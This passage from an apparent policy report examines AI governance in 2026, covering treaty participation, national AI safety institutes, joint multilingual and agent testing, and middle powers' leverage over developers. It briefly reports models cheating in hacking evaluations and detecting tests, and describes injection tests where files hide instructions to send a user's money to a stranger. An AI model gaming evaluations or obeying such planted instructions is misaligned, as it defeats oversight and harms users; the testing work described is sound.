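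The American alternative is the supply-chain partnership Pax Silica. Ten partners, including Argentina, El Salvador and Kazakhstan, joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The State Department expects to make three awards of $1 million to $50 million each, starting with a system to speed technology shipments through Panama's ports. Several of the experts questioned what the partnership had to offer without a public plan.

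Both offers are mainly about access. Nothing announced so far would give a member any say over how American or Chinese companies test their most advanced models. A middle-income country could join either organisation, or perhaps both, and still need another forum to influence that testing.

### Counting who takes part

As of 2024, 118 of the UN's 193 members had joined none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives, and only seven countries had joined them all. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) repeats these figures from a UN advisory report, and Camelli and de Mooij also cite the 118. Dozens more countries have since endorsed the summit texts in Paris and New Delhi. Only the G7 countries could have joined all seven initiatives, because one was a statement by G7 ministers.

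A newer index of 40 countries shows that six signed all five main international declarations on AI safety. That is a better measure of interest in safety, but it covers only countries chosen for the index.

In a January 2026 study, Okolo and Raji went through the main AI treaties, standards and meetings one at a time and recorded which Global Majority countries took part, but did not build a dataset or calculate an overall rate. They define the Global Majority as countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have been economically marginalised and whose people have been treated as racial minorities.

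| Instrument | Participation by Global Majority countries |
|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | None of 16 signatories by July 2025; five Latin American countries helped to negotiate it |
| OECD AI principles | Four members (Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico) and at least five other adherents, including Brazil and Egypt |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Open to all 194 member states |
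| Africa Declaration on AI, 2025 | 49 of the African Union's 55 members |

African governments are willing to sign AI agreements when an African country hosts the talks. They signed a declaration at a summit in Rwanda that proposes a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. The declaration is about development, so it doesn't show how the same governments would vote on testing frontier AI models.

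Counts like these measure presence and are weak evidence of influence. Okolo and Raji themselves object to inviting countries to sign agreements that others have already drafted, and their objection applies to both the New Delhi declaration and the September call.

### Why Kenya and South Africa signed in September and India and Brazil did not

None of the four governments has given a detailed public explanation, so what follows is inference from their records.

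The text offered poorer countries a promise to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". Kenya already belongs to the network of safety institutes, so for Kenya the passage on access to evaluators was a request for help with work it had begun. Kenya has no frontier developer to protect, and it gained a place beside Germany and Canada while giving up almost nothing.

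The same reasoning applies to South Africa, which may also have wanted to continue the role it took up as G20 president. Its history could have influenced it too, because it gave up its own nuclear weapons and has long supported disarmament through international institutions. A proposal for a body that verifies compliance might seem less threatening to South Africa than to India.

India had more to lose by signing. It hopes to produce its own advanced models, distrusts arrangements that separate those who have a technology from those who don't, and had staked its prestige on a declaration that avoided the word "risk". Signing a text about losing control of AI seven months later would have noticeably changed its tone. India accepted strong language on severe risk at both Bletchley and Seoul, so none of this means that it rejects the subject.

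Brazil is harder to explain, because its speakers had publicly expressed concern about digital domination and its own AI bill is fairly strict. It might have objected to a text drafted in Oslo and Helsinki because it wanted the UN to lead, although the call was for UN members to build on existing mechanisms. The reason could also simply be timing, since Brazil was two weeks from a presidential election when the call came out.

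Group membership doesn't explain the split. Among BRICS members, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates signed, while Brazil, India and Indonesia did not. Kenya, India and Brazil had all been guests at the same G7 summit in June. Size and industrial ambition fit somewhat better, since the three countries that did not sign have the largest economies of these five BRICS members. That pattern rests on very few cases, and the call remains open, so one late signature from Indonesia or Brazil would weaken it.

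## Can countries without frontier laboratories test frontier models?

Once a developer puts a model on sale, any government can open an account and query it. Testing the model before its release, or with its safeguards off, requires the developer's help. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had that help for most of its three years, but Britain found in September 2026 that it can stop. Several other governments have founded institutes of their own.

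### What a government needs

What testers can learn about a model depends on their access to it. With a customer account, they can see how it behaves with its safeguards on. To learn what a criminal could do after getting round the safeguards, they need a version without them, which only the developer can supply if the model is closed. British testers see many models early but get no information about how companies train them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

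Open models are easier to test because a government can run them on its own computers and remove the safeguards without anyone's permission. In July 2026 AISI reported that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. So a country without special access to closed models can still measure roughly where the frontier was half a year ago, as long as Chinese companies keep releasing open models. AISI warned that the gap might not stay this narrow, because open models may not repeat the latest jumps.

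Skilled staff are scarce, and governments mostly have to recruit them from the industry they will examine. AISI pays staff below senior level up to £145,000 a year, and The Star reports that many of its staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars. AISI's chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined.

Computing is less of an obstacle than it sounds, at least for a single test. A typical run of AISI's hardest hacking exercise cost $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Larger programmes need much more, and developers often provide it. techUK's *Budget Bytes* says a new British biosecurity initiative will receive £165 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. Poorer evaluators depend on such gifts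 from project to project. IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages, used credits from five short-term sources, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

Testers also need a secure environment, since a model that can break into networks might break out of a poorly isolated test. Japan Today reported in *Japan seeks access to Anthropic AI amid cyberattack concerns* that Japan was already preparing an environment to run Anthropic's Claude Mythos while negotiating for access in May 2026. A government can build such an environment alone, but the developer still decides whether to provide the model.

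Even a well-equipped institute can get wrong results. AISI found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and some models can detect when they are being tested. If the developer won't disclose the training data, outsiders may not know whether it includes the test questions.

### The network and its joint tests

Governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to connect their AI safety institutes, and the network started that November. Its members are still the ten founders, and Kenya is the only African one. China and India have similar institutes but aren't members. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

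The network has no laboratory. One to three members lead each joint test, and the others translate, check answers or do extra runs. The United States, Britain and Singapore led a pilot in November 2024. Two larger exercises followed in 2025, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by November 2026.

Singapore led the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards hold in languages other than English (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The institutes started with about 700 English prompts on violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on these prompts in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. A third model judged the answers,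 and human speakers checked its judgements.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English result. The weakest safeguard was protection against attempts to override the models' instructions. In Kiswahili, Telugu and several other languages, the models sometimes warned the user but still gave part of the harmful instructions.

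The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which act through software tools as well as answering questions. In one type of task, an agent reads a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, and it passes if it completes its assigned task and ignores the instruction. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two unnamed models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. The best of these results was worse than the weakest category in the previous exercise, although the models and tasks were different.

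The samples were small. If the 156 tasks were a random sample, a pass rate of 46% would have a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 156), or about eight percentage points either way. The gap between the best and worst languages is probably real, but a ranking of languages with similar pass rates would mean little.

The models that judged the agents were a bigger problem. They disagreed with human annotators on 15 to 41% of tasks, depending on the model and language. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, the kind of languages where small institutes most need an automatic substitute for expensive annotators.

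For the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 40 professional-level puzzles and 79 mostly easier ones. The choice of puzzles affected the score far more than anything else they varied. Rewording the agent's instructions made no significant difference. Ten attempts at each puzzle were hardly more informative than five, so a government with little computing power could run five and halve its computing bill.

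Both reports treat the results as secondary to the methods, and neither describes a test of an unreleased model. The members therefore learned how to test frontier models, but the exercises did not show that most members can get access to one before its release.

Kenya checked answers in Kiswahili in the first exercise, and in the second it also wrote ten tasks about fraud, such as phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments. Adan and colleagues use the case to argue that taking part in an evaluation doesn't give a country authority over it. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work.

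Canada has no documented model runs either, even though it is rich, which complicates the argument. Adan and colleagues worked from published documents, so they can't tell whether Canada or Kenya chose its role. Either way, Kenya couldn't repeat the exercise on next year's models unless somebody else offered to run them.

### Six institutes compared

| Body | Budget | Staff | Legal powers | Access to restricted or unreleased models |
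|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About £66 million a year | About 100 | None | Early access by voluntary agreement |
| Japan | – | About 23 | None known | Government obtained Mythos in 2026 |
| Singapore | S$10 million a year | – | None known | None known |
| South Korea | 10 to 20 billion won a year, planned | At least 30, planned | None known | None known |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | – | None known | None known |
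| EU (AI Office) | – | – | Can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines | Legal power since August 2026 |

A dash marks a missing figure. The Japanese and Korean numbers date from the institutes' early days. The British budget comes from Mint's *AI oversight*, which puts the American equivalent at $10 million a year. At October's exchange rate, Britain spends about eleven times as much as Singapore. Britain has since promised its institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

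In spring 2026, Britain's was the only government outside the United States whose testers had access to Mythos. The EU did not have access, despite the AI Act. Money, skill, an early start and a close alliance with the United States all help explain Britain's advantage.

Japan's government and some of its banks got Mythos a little later. Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on a visit that access would come within two weeks. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes access for governments that want to assess a model from access for independent evaluators and for defenders who use it to find weaknesses. Japan mainly wanted Mythos for defence, and the company can provide that access without letting anyone judge whether the model should be on sale.

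Newer institutes may be able to catch up. The Australian minister Andrew Charlton says his country's institute is already testing the most powerful models, though he doesn't make clear on what terms.

### What a British test found in December 2026

AISI spent five months building a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate way in. It expected no model released in 2026 to get through. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got through in all twelve attempts, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all eleven attempts that ran to the end. An older OpenAI model failed every time.

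The result has several limits. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, though no passwords. The tested versions had no safeguards against hacking, and nobody was defending the network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. It still told organisations to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

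The prime minister saw the findings before he gave a speech on AI, so the government didn't have to rely on OpenAI's description of the model. But OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about two weeks before AISI published the findings on 1 December. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards. AISI had no say in whether those safeguards were enough.

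### How Washington interrupted British access

AISI's early access looked secure in the first half of the year. It published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model in April. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI also had access to Anthropic's Fable before its release.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, the first of its models that it had not shown to AISI. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* dates the next launches to 22 September. That week Politico revealed that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from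 AISI until American authorities had tested them.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior official defending it as "our policy with every new frontier model". That seems somewhat inconsistent with the handling of GPT-6 Astra, unless the American review of that model had finished first. It is unclear whether the request explains why AISI never got Mythos 5.1. There is a reasonable case for the policy, since a model that finds weaknesses in American systems is dangerous to share before somebody has fixed them. But a delay of a few weeks can use up all the time a foreign tester would have had before release.

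On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again get early access to the most powerful models. Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, credited a meeting between ministers and technology executives that King Charles had hosted in September. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that anyone relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The arrangement has since held for at least one launch, GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

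Britain had always needed the companies' consent to test their models, and after September it evidently needed the US government's as well. No law entitled it to either. In The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex says that an institute dependent on volunteered models "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. A British law could keep an untested model off the British market, but it couldn't make the US government allow the testing.

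### From shared evidence to a norm

The International AI Safety Report is the main attempt to give governments a common account of the evidence. It reviews research but does not recommend policy. Countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned it, and Yoshua Bengio leads the writing. An interim edition came out before the Seoul summit. Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, sent Parliament the final version on 29 January 2025 (Kyle, 2025), and a second edition followed a year later.

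The International AI Safety Report's effect on the summit texts is hard to see. Ministers in Seoul wrote the strongest passages on severe risk of any summit with only the interim edition, while leaders in Paris left severe risk out even though they had the full report. Agreed evidence may help governments that already want to act, but it didn't persuade France, which hosted the Paris summit and had other priorities.

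Common definitions of failure are less visible than other requirements for testing, but they may matter more. In the 2025 exercise, when an agent started to carry out a theft and then stopped to ask for clarification, human annotators counted this as a failure, but some of the judge models counted it as a pass. Two countries that disagreed in the same way could test the same model and publish opposite results. Annotators also had to decide whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name, a question that people in Nairobi and Tokyo could easily answer differently.

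In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement. Most are modest: tests should have a clear objective, others should be able to repeat them, and evaluators should consider different languages and cultures. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists matters the members hadn't settled, including how much to disclose about dangerous abilities. More detailed guidance followed in July, with advice on choosing tests, making results comparable and getting a model to perform at its best. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance builds on an American government document.

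The US government rejects global rules on AI, yet it takes part in the network. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, said the February consensus reflected much of its own work and promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The government seems content to help develop the measurements as long as they carry no obligations.

Regulators and customers could later turn the network's tests into a norm by requiring them. EU law already requires developers to evaluate the largest models with state-of-the-art methods, and EU regulators could use the network's guidance to decide which methods qualify. A hospital or a ministry could ask for the same tests in a contract.

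### Authority or approval?

The best evidence that testing gives Britain real influence is that it has led to fixes, a more concrete result than any summit declaration has produced. According to CEPA, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped people develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar result from its work with the American institute, which found a way to take over computers that an OpenAI agent was using that worked about 50% of the time.

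However, the company also wanted to fix these flaws. If AISI found a model too dangerous to sell, it would be in conflict with the developer and could only publish the finding or tell ministers. The Star reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Most of those models are on sale. A developer can then truthfully tell customers that a respected government body tested its product, which sounds like approval.

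British secrecy makes this worse, because outsiders often can't tell whether a model passed, failed or never reached the testers. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025. Three months later, an MP asked whether four named developers had given AISI early access to their latest models, and Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government gives no running commentary on such things. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that its request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

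On balance, testing has given Britain influence over how developers fix their models but very little over whether they release them. That influence is still useful, and even a reliable warning would be an improvement for a country like Kenya. AISI could reduce the risk that its testing is taken as approval by publishing, for every major launch, which version it received, how long it had to test it and which serious problems remained, without the dangerous details. The network Britain coordinates already recommends that evaluators explain their methods and choices.

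## What leverage do middle powers have over AI companies and the two leading states?

Britain's testers see American models early because the developers and the White House allow it. To insist on access, a government needs leverage, meaning something it can withhold that the other side would miss. Middle powers have customers, chipmaking machines, memory chips, electricity, capital and researchers. Apart from the EU's use of its market, they have done little to secure safety rules with any of these.

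| Source of leverage | Main holders | How a government could use it | Time to take effect | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | EU, India, Japan, United Kingdom | Refuse sales of an untested model | Weeks under existing law, a year or more for a new one | Loss of the model; American tariffs |
| Public procurement | EU, Japan, South Korea | Buy only tested models | Months, as contracts come up | Fewer bidders; trade complaints |
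| Chipmaking equipment | Netherlands, Germany, Japan | Withhold export licences | A year or more | Lost sales; loss of American parts |
| Memory chips | South Korea | Withhold export licences | Weeks or months | Lost exports; loss of American processors |
| Energy and sites | Canada, Nordic countries, Gulf states | Attach conditions to permits | Immediate, but only before construction | The project goes elsewhere |
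| Investment capital | UAE, Qatar, Norway | Attach conditions to funding | The next funding round | Exclusion from the deal |
| Researchers | United Kingdom, Canada, France, India | Hire them as public testers | Years | High salaries |

The timings are rough estimates and assume a government that is willing to act.

### Customers

The EU can act fastest, because the AI Act already lets the European Commission restrict a model that breaks its rules. The EU can also withhold access to a large market. When it joined an American technology partnership in June 2026, the State Department called it the largest single market on Earth, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). But a ban would hurt the developer's customers too. A German manufacturer that has built its planning software on an American model would probably lobby against the ban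 as hard as the developer would.

Public procurement is a less dramatic form of leverage but may be a more useful one. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of services, works and supplies a year, or 13.6% of the EU's GDP, according to Brookings. Most of that has nothing to do with AI, but if 1% of it went on AI and cloud services, that would be €20 billion a year. By comparison, the EU and its members are offering a one-off sum of up to €10 billion to help build as many as seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres.

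Brookings wants governments to commit a fixed share of their purchases in areas such as telecoms and critical infrastructure, and to open their tenders to one another's suppliers. This is meant to give European, Japanese and Korean companies their first big customers, but the same contracts could require an independent safety test. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives similarly proposes that public contracts require auditability and human oversight. World Trade Organization rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, so a test that every bidder has to pass should be easier to defend than a preference for European bidders.

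### Machines and memory

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. German companies supply its optics, and Japan is strong in chip materials and equipment. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. Nvidia could not quickly replace any of these suppliers, so in principle they give middle powers their strongest leverage.

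Export bans on chipmaking machines or memory would be very hard to use for AI safety. Machines that are already installed keep working, so refusing to ship new ones would mainly reduce chip output a year or more later. A memory ban would cause shortages sooner, but it couldn't easily single out a company that skipped a test. It would affect every buyer of AI processors, including European hospitals and developers who had tested their models properly.

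The United States could also retaliate with restrictions of its own. Its export rules already reach some equipment made abroad with American technology, and South Korea and Europe both buy American processors. The Netherlands has used its control over ASML's best machines by never licensing their export to China, but Washington wanted it to do so. China has leverage further up the supply chain. It is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%, according to International Energy Agency data in The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*.

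Brookings argues that middle powers should not use these industries to apply pressure, because doing so would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It prefers to see mutual dependence as a reason for all sides to show restraint. That seems right. An ally's supply of chipmaking machines or memory chips might deter Washington from cutting it off completely, but a threat to stop the world's chip production over a missing safety test would not be credible.

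### Sites, money and people

A country with spare electricity has the most leverage over an AI company before a data centre is built. Afterwards, the company has billions of dollars invested in the site, but the host has built power lines and promised jobs, and the company can copy its models to a site elsewhere. Hosts also compete with one another, even within the EU, so a government that demanded testing before release might lose the project to a neighbour. A duty to report serious incidents at the site would be easier to get because it would be a small burden on the company.

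A country that hosts a data centre doesn't fully control it. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, which had given Chinese companies access to chips they could not import. American law therefore affects who may rent computers in Singapore or Abu Dhabi.

Capital gives middle powers even less influence. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle may spend more than $700 billion in total in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, so no single foreign investor is indispensable. Abu Dhabi's MGX can negotiate over the data centres it helps to finance. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and can vote at annual meetings, but the founders of Meta and Alphabet hold special shares that let them outvote all other shareholders.

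A democracy can't order its AI researchers home from San Francisco, and it would struggle to match what they earn there. But it can hire a few dozen researchers to test models, as Britain has, which gives it the expertise to use its other leverage sensibly.

### What Washington can withhold

On 12 June 2026, a US order barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's most advanced models. The company did not restore the models until 1 July. The US government was able to cut off users in allied countries without a treaty or a trade dispute.

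Anthropic could not check nationality, so the order also cut off American customers, which probably gave Washington a reason to end it quickly. This protected foreign customers only by accident. If developers learn to verify nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners and would be much easier for the government to keep in place.

Middle powers depend on American companies for cloud services and processors as well as AI models. A hospital in Lyon may rent a model from one American company and store its records on another's cloud service, and both companies must obey American orders. Building domestic models removes only part of this dependence. Japan's Noetra, for instance, will still run on Nvidia processors. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in December that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year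 (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

Trade is the other way to apply pressure. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives cites a study of submissions to American trade negotiators, which found that ten technology lobby groups had made 260 complaints about rules in more than 40 countries. Limits on moving data across borders drew the most complaints, followed by digital services taxes and cloud regulation. Canada, the EU and Brazil were among the main targets.

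US trade pressure can make a middle power back down. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Ottawa dropped the tax two days later. A government that gave up a tax to save trade talks might also give up an AI testing rule.

### The Chinese alternative

Chinese open-weight models give middle powers a partial alternative to closed American ones. Brookings describes the best of them as near the frontier and very cheap, and recommends keeping open models as a fallback in case access to closed models is restricted. No government can withdraw a model that a hospital has already copied to its own computers. A credible fallback also makes an American threat to cut off access less frightening.

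The developer of an open model can stop releasing new versions, and an old model loses value quickly. Users must also find hidden weaknesses themselves, and no supplier is obliged to fix them. Security services may refuse to let a Chinese system control a power grid or a port, whatever it costs. Anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, so a government that promotes such models for independence makes dangerous abilities harder to control. Washington might also penalise countries that rely on these models.

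These risks are manageable for tasks like drafting letters or summarising records. But a country that wants frontier-level help with cyber defence still has to deal with the United States, at least for the few months before open models catch up.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States has responded to this search for alternatives with Pax Silica, a supply-chain partnership that covers everything from minerals and energy to chips and AI models. Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed the founding declaration with the United States in December 2025, according to VOA (2026). The Standard reports that the partnership had 26 signatories by late November 2026.

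Pax Silica's architect, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, has said that the G7 and G20 were not designed to manage an AI economy. XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica* reports that he also presented the partnership as an alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, which emphasizes digital sovereignty. He thinks digital sovereignty can lead countries to pay for duplicate, inefficient systems.

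France saw Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited by Tao (2026) in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper. The EU joined in June anyway, along with Germany, the Netherlands and Greece. infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, a translation of a critique from the French site Mediapart, calls the result an advanced form of vassalage, which is too strong a term for a non-binding declaration.

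The benefits are vague too. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the money Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

On 15 November 2026, ten of the partners went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints it. The signatories agree that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is a shared task. Sensitive technologies include goods, software and knowledge whose theft would give a hostile actor a military advantage or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes the ports, networks and energy systems behind AI supply chains.

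They also plan five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) says the participants discussed what these groups could deliver in six months. The declaration uses the Trump administration's preferred term, "super intelligence", throughout, and a footnote explains that for some participants this means artificial intelligence.

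The text does not cover testing frontier models or warning partners when one goes wrong. Days before the signing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American and Chinese officials would use talks in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other about AI safety problems and share testing methods, VOA reports. The United States was discussing with its main rival the same measures requested in the September call, while its partners signed a text about supply chains. The security group could still take up testing, but nobody has said that it will.

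### Who signed both texts

Australia, Singapore and the UAE are the only countries on both the San Francisco list and the launch list of the September call.

| Governments | September call | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Singapore, UAE | Yes | Yes |
| India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, South Korea, United Kingdom | No | Yes |
| Germany, Netherlands, European Commission | Yes | Announced, not confirmed |
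| Sweden | No | Announced, not confirmed |
| Canada, Finland, Kenya, Norway and eleven others | Yes | No |
| United States | No | Yes |

Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign the following week, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Anews. None of them is known to have signed by early December. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported the resistance three days before the ceremony. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* reports that the Commission had reservations about the vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and the possible effect on the EU's freedom to regulate. The footnote may have been meant to address the reservation about "superintelligence".

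The third reservation matters most for AI safety. In June, 35 governments and companies endorsed a separate American statement that promises "innovation-friendly" regulation. Reuters then obtained a draft State Department letter to those signatories. According to Brookings, the draft described Pax Silica as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." This was obviously aimed at China's World AI Cooperation Organization, though the draft did not name China. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. A German official could reasonably wonder whether the United States would see a common rule on mandatory testing as a conflict.

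### Hedging

Governments that sign with several rival camps are usually hedging, so that a break with any one of them does less damage. At least seven countries behind the September call, including Finland, which co-wrote it, also belong to Pax Silica. Kazakhstan has gone furthest by also joining the Chinese organisation, which now has 37 members. Within days of signing in San Francisco, Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety, and Singapore's prime minister discussed cooperation in health care and manufacturing with Chinese leaders.

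Japan and South Korea hedge in another way. They signed the American text and stayed out of the September call, but they are paying to develop their own models. South Korea subsidises several competing groups of companies, and Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models. Both countries want to remain American allies rather than stay neutral between Washington and Beijing, but they also want to suffer less if an American order cuts them off.

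India spreads its commitments more widely. It signed in San Francisco, led the New Delhi declaration, and joined Brazil and China in the BRICS statement that put the UN at the centre of AI governance. It can accept a text about supply chains because such a text promises investment without limiting Indian developers. The September call offered India less investment and possibly more limits on its developers.

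Some European governments are hedging through investment. At the Paris meeting with European companies on 2 December, the leaders of Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands, France, Finland and Croatia signed an AI pledge. Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands are also among the expected San Francisco signatories. CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos* lists the leaders and the eight companies that also signed the pledge. Mistral and ASML promised to develop computing capacity in Europe, and BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML promised to create large centres for chip design. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth just over €3 billion in total. The Commission is also preparing a fund that could buy stakes in AI, chip and satellite companies.

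Hedging is sensible for each country, but it makes joint pressure harder. A government that has just promised to protect American supply chains can't easily threaten to interrupt them. A government that wants early access to the next model has a reason not to lead a boycott of it.

### If the EU and Canada refused an untested model

If the EU and Canada decided in 2027 to ban the sale of any new frontier model that an independent evaluator hadn't tested, they would first have to legislate. The EU's AI Act doesn't require an outside evaluator. The last amendment to the Act took seven months from proposal to adoption, and this one would be more contentious. Canada would have further to go. Its proposed AI law died in Parliament, and the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives points out that the country still had no functioning AI law when India held its summit in February 2026.

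Now take an invented developer that expects its new model to earn $10 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU and Canada. The model will be competitive for six months, so those two markets are worth $1 billion. The test costs $20 million and delays the launch there by four weeks:

- Taking the test costs about $174 million, made up of $154 million in lost sales and the $20 million fee.
- Staying out costs $1 billion, less whatever the developer would have spent on serving those customers.

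The developer takes the test. If the evaluator needed five months, the delay alone would cost about $830 million, and staying out would look almost as attractive as taking the test. The pressure therefore depends on having enough qualified evaluators to work quickly, and neither market has enough of them today.

The developer would still launch in the United States on the original date. People there, including criminals, would have the model for four weeks before Europe's evaluators finished. The rest of the world would benefit only if the developer fixed the flaws they found in every version of the model, as OpenAI did after British tests of GPT-5, or chose to launch everywhere on the same date.

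Open models would be difficult to fit into the rule. If the rule covered them, European companies would lose legal access to their fallback until somebody paid for the tests, though anyone could still download the files from abroad. If it exempted them, untested Chinese models would replace tested American ones, and the US government could fairly complain of discrimination.

Washington could also block the arrangement by telling the developer not to show its model to foreign testers, as it did to Britain for a few weeks in 2026. Even a willing developer would then be unable to comply. Brookings expects that even a much milder European effort might provoke threats over chip licences, cloud contracts, security ties and tariffs on semiconductors. Canada sends most of its exports to the United States and has given way before, so it would probably be the first to waver.

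The most workable testing requirement would accept a test by any competent institute, including the American one, and let the model go on sale if the evaluator missed a deadline. That would remove Washington's best objection. It would also mean relying on American testers to judge American models, but the EU and Canada would at least have made a test compulsory. Their leverage looks strong against a company, but it is much weaker against a US administration that has decided to punish somebody as a warning to others.

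### Is the gap too wide?

Brookings argues that middle powers can keep some real choice if they act together. Under its proposal, Europe, Japan and South Korea would share the work that needs scale, such as large training runs and testing, while each kept control of how it uses AI. They would concentrate on robots, factories and critical infrastructure, where American platforms are less entrenched. They would also focus on uses where trust matters more than price, because China is already ahead on cost. Members that contributed would get access, and no single member could block a major decision.

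The proposal takes Airbus as its model, which had its own balance sheet and binding orders from airlines. It treats Gaia-X as a warning, because that European cloud project spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American companies.

A Financial Times column, published in Spanish by Búsqueda, doubts that this can work. Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it went public in November, more than sixty times Mistral's recent valuation of about $24 billion. Europe also relies on the United States for fossil fuels, and switching to renewables would make it more dependent on China. Nobody can speak for the middle powers as a group, because Japan and South Korea have a long history of tension and India may reject the label.

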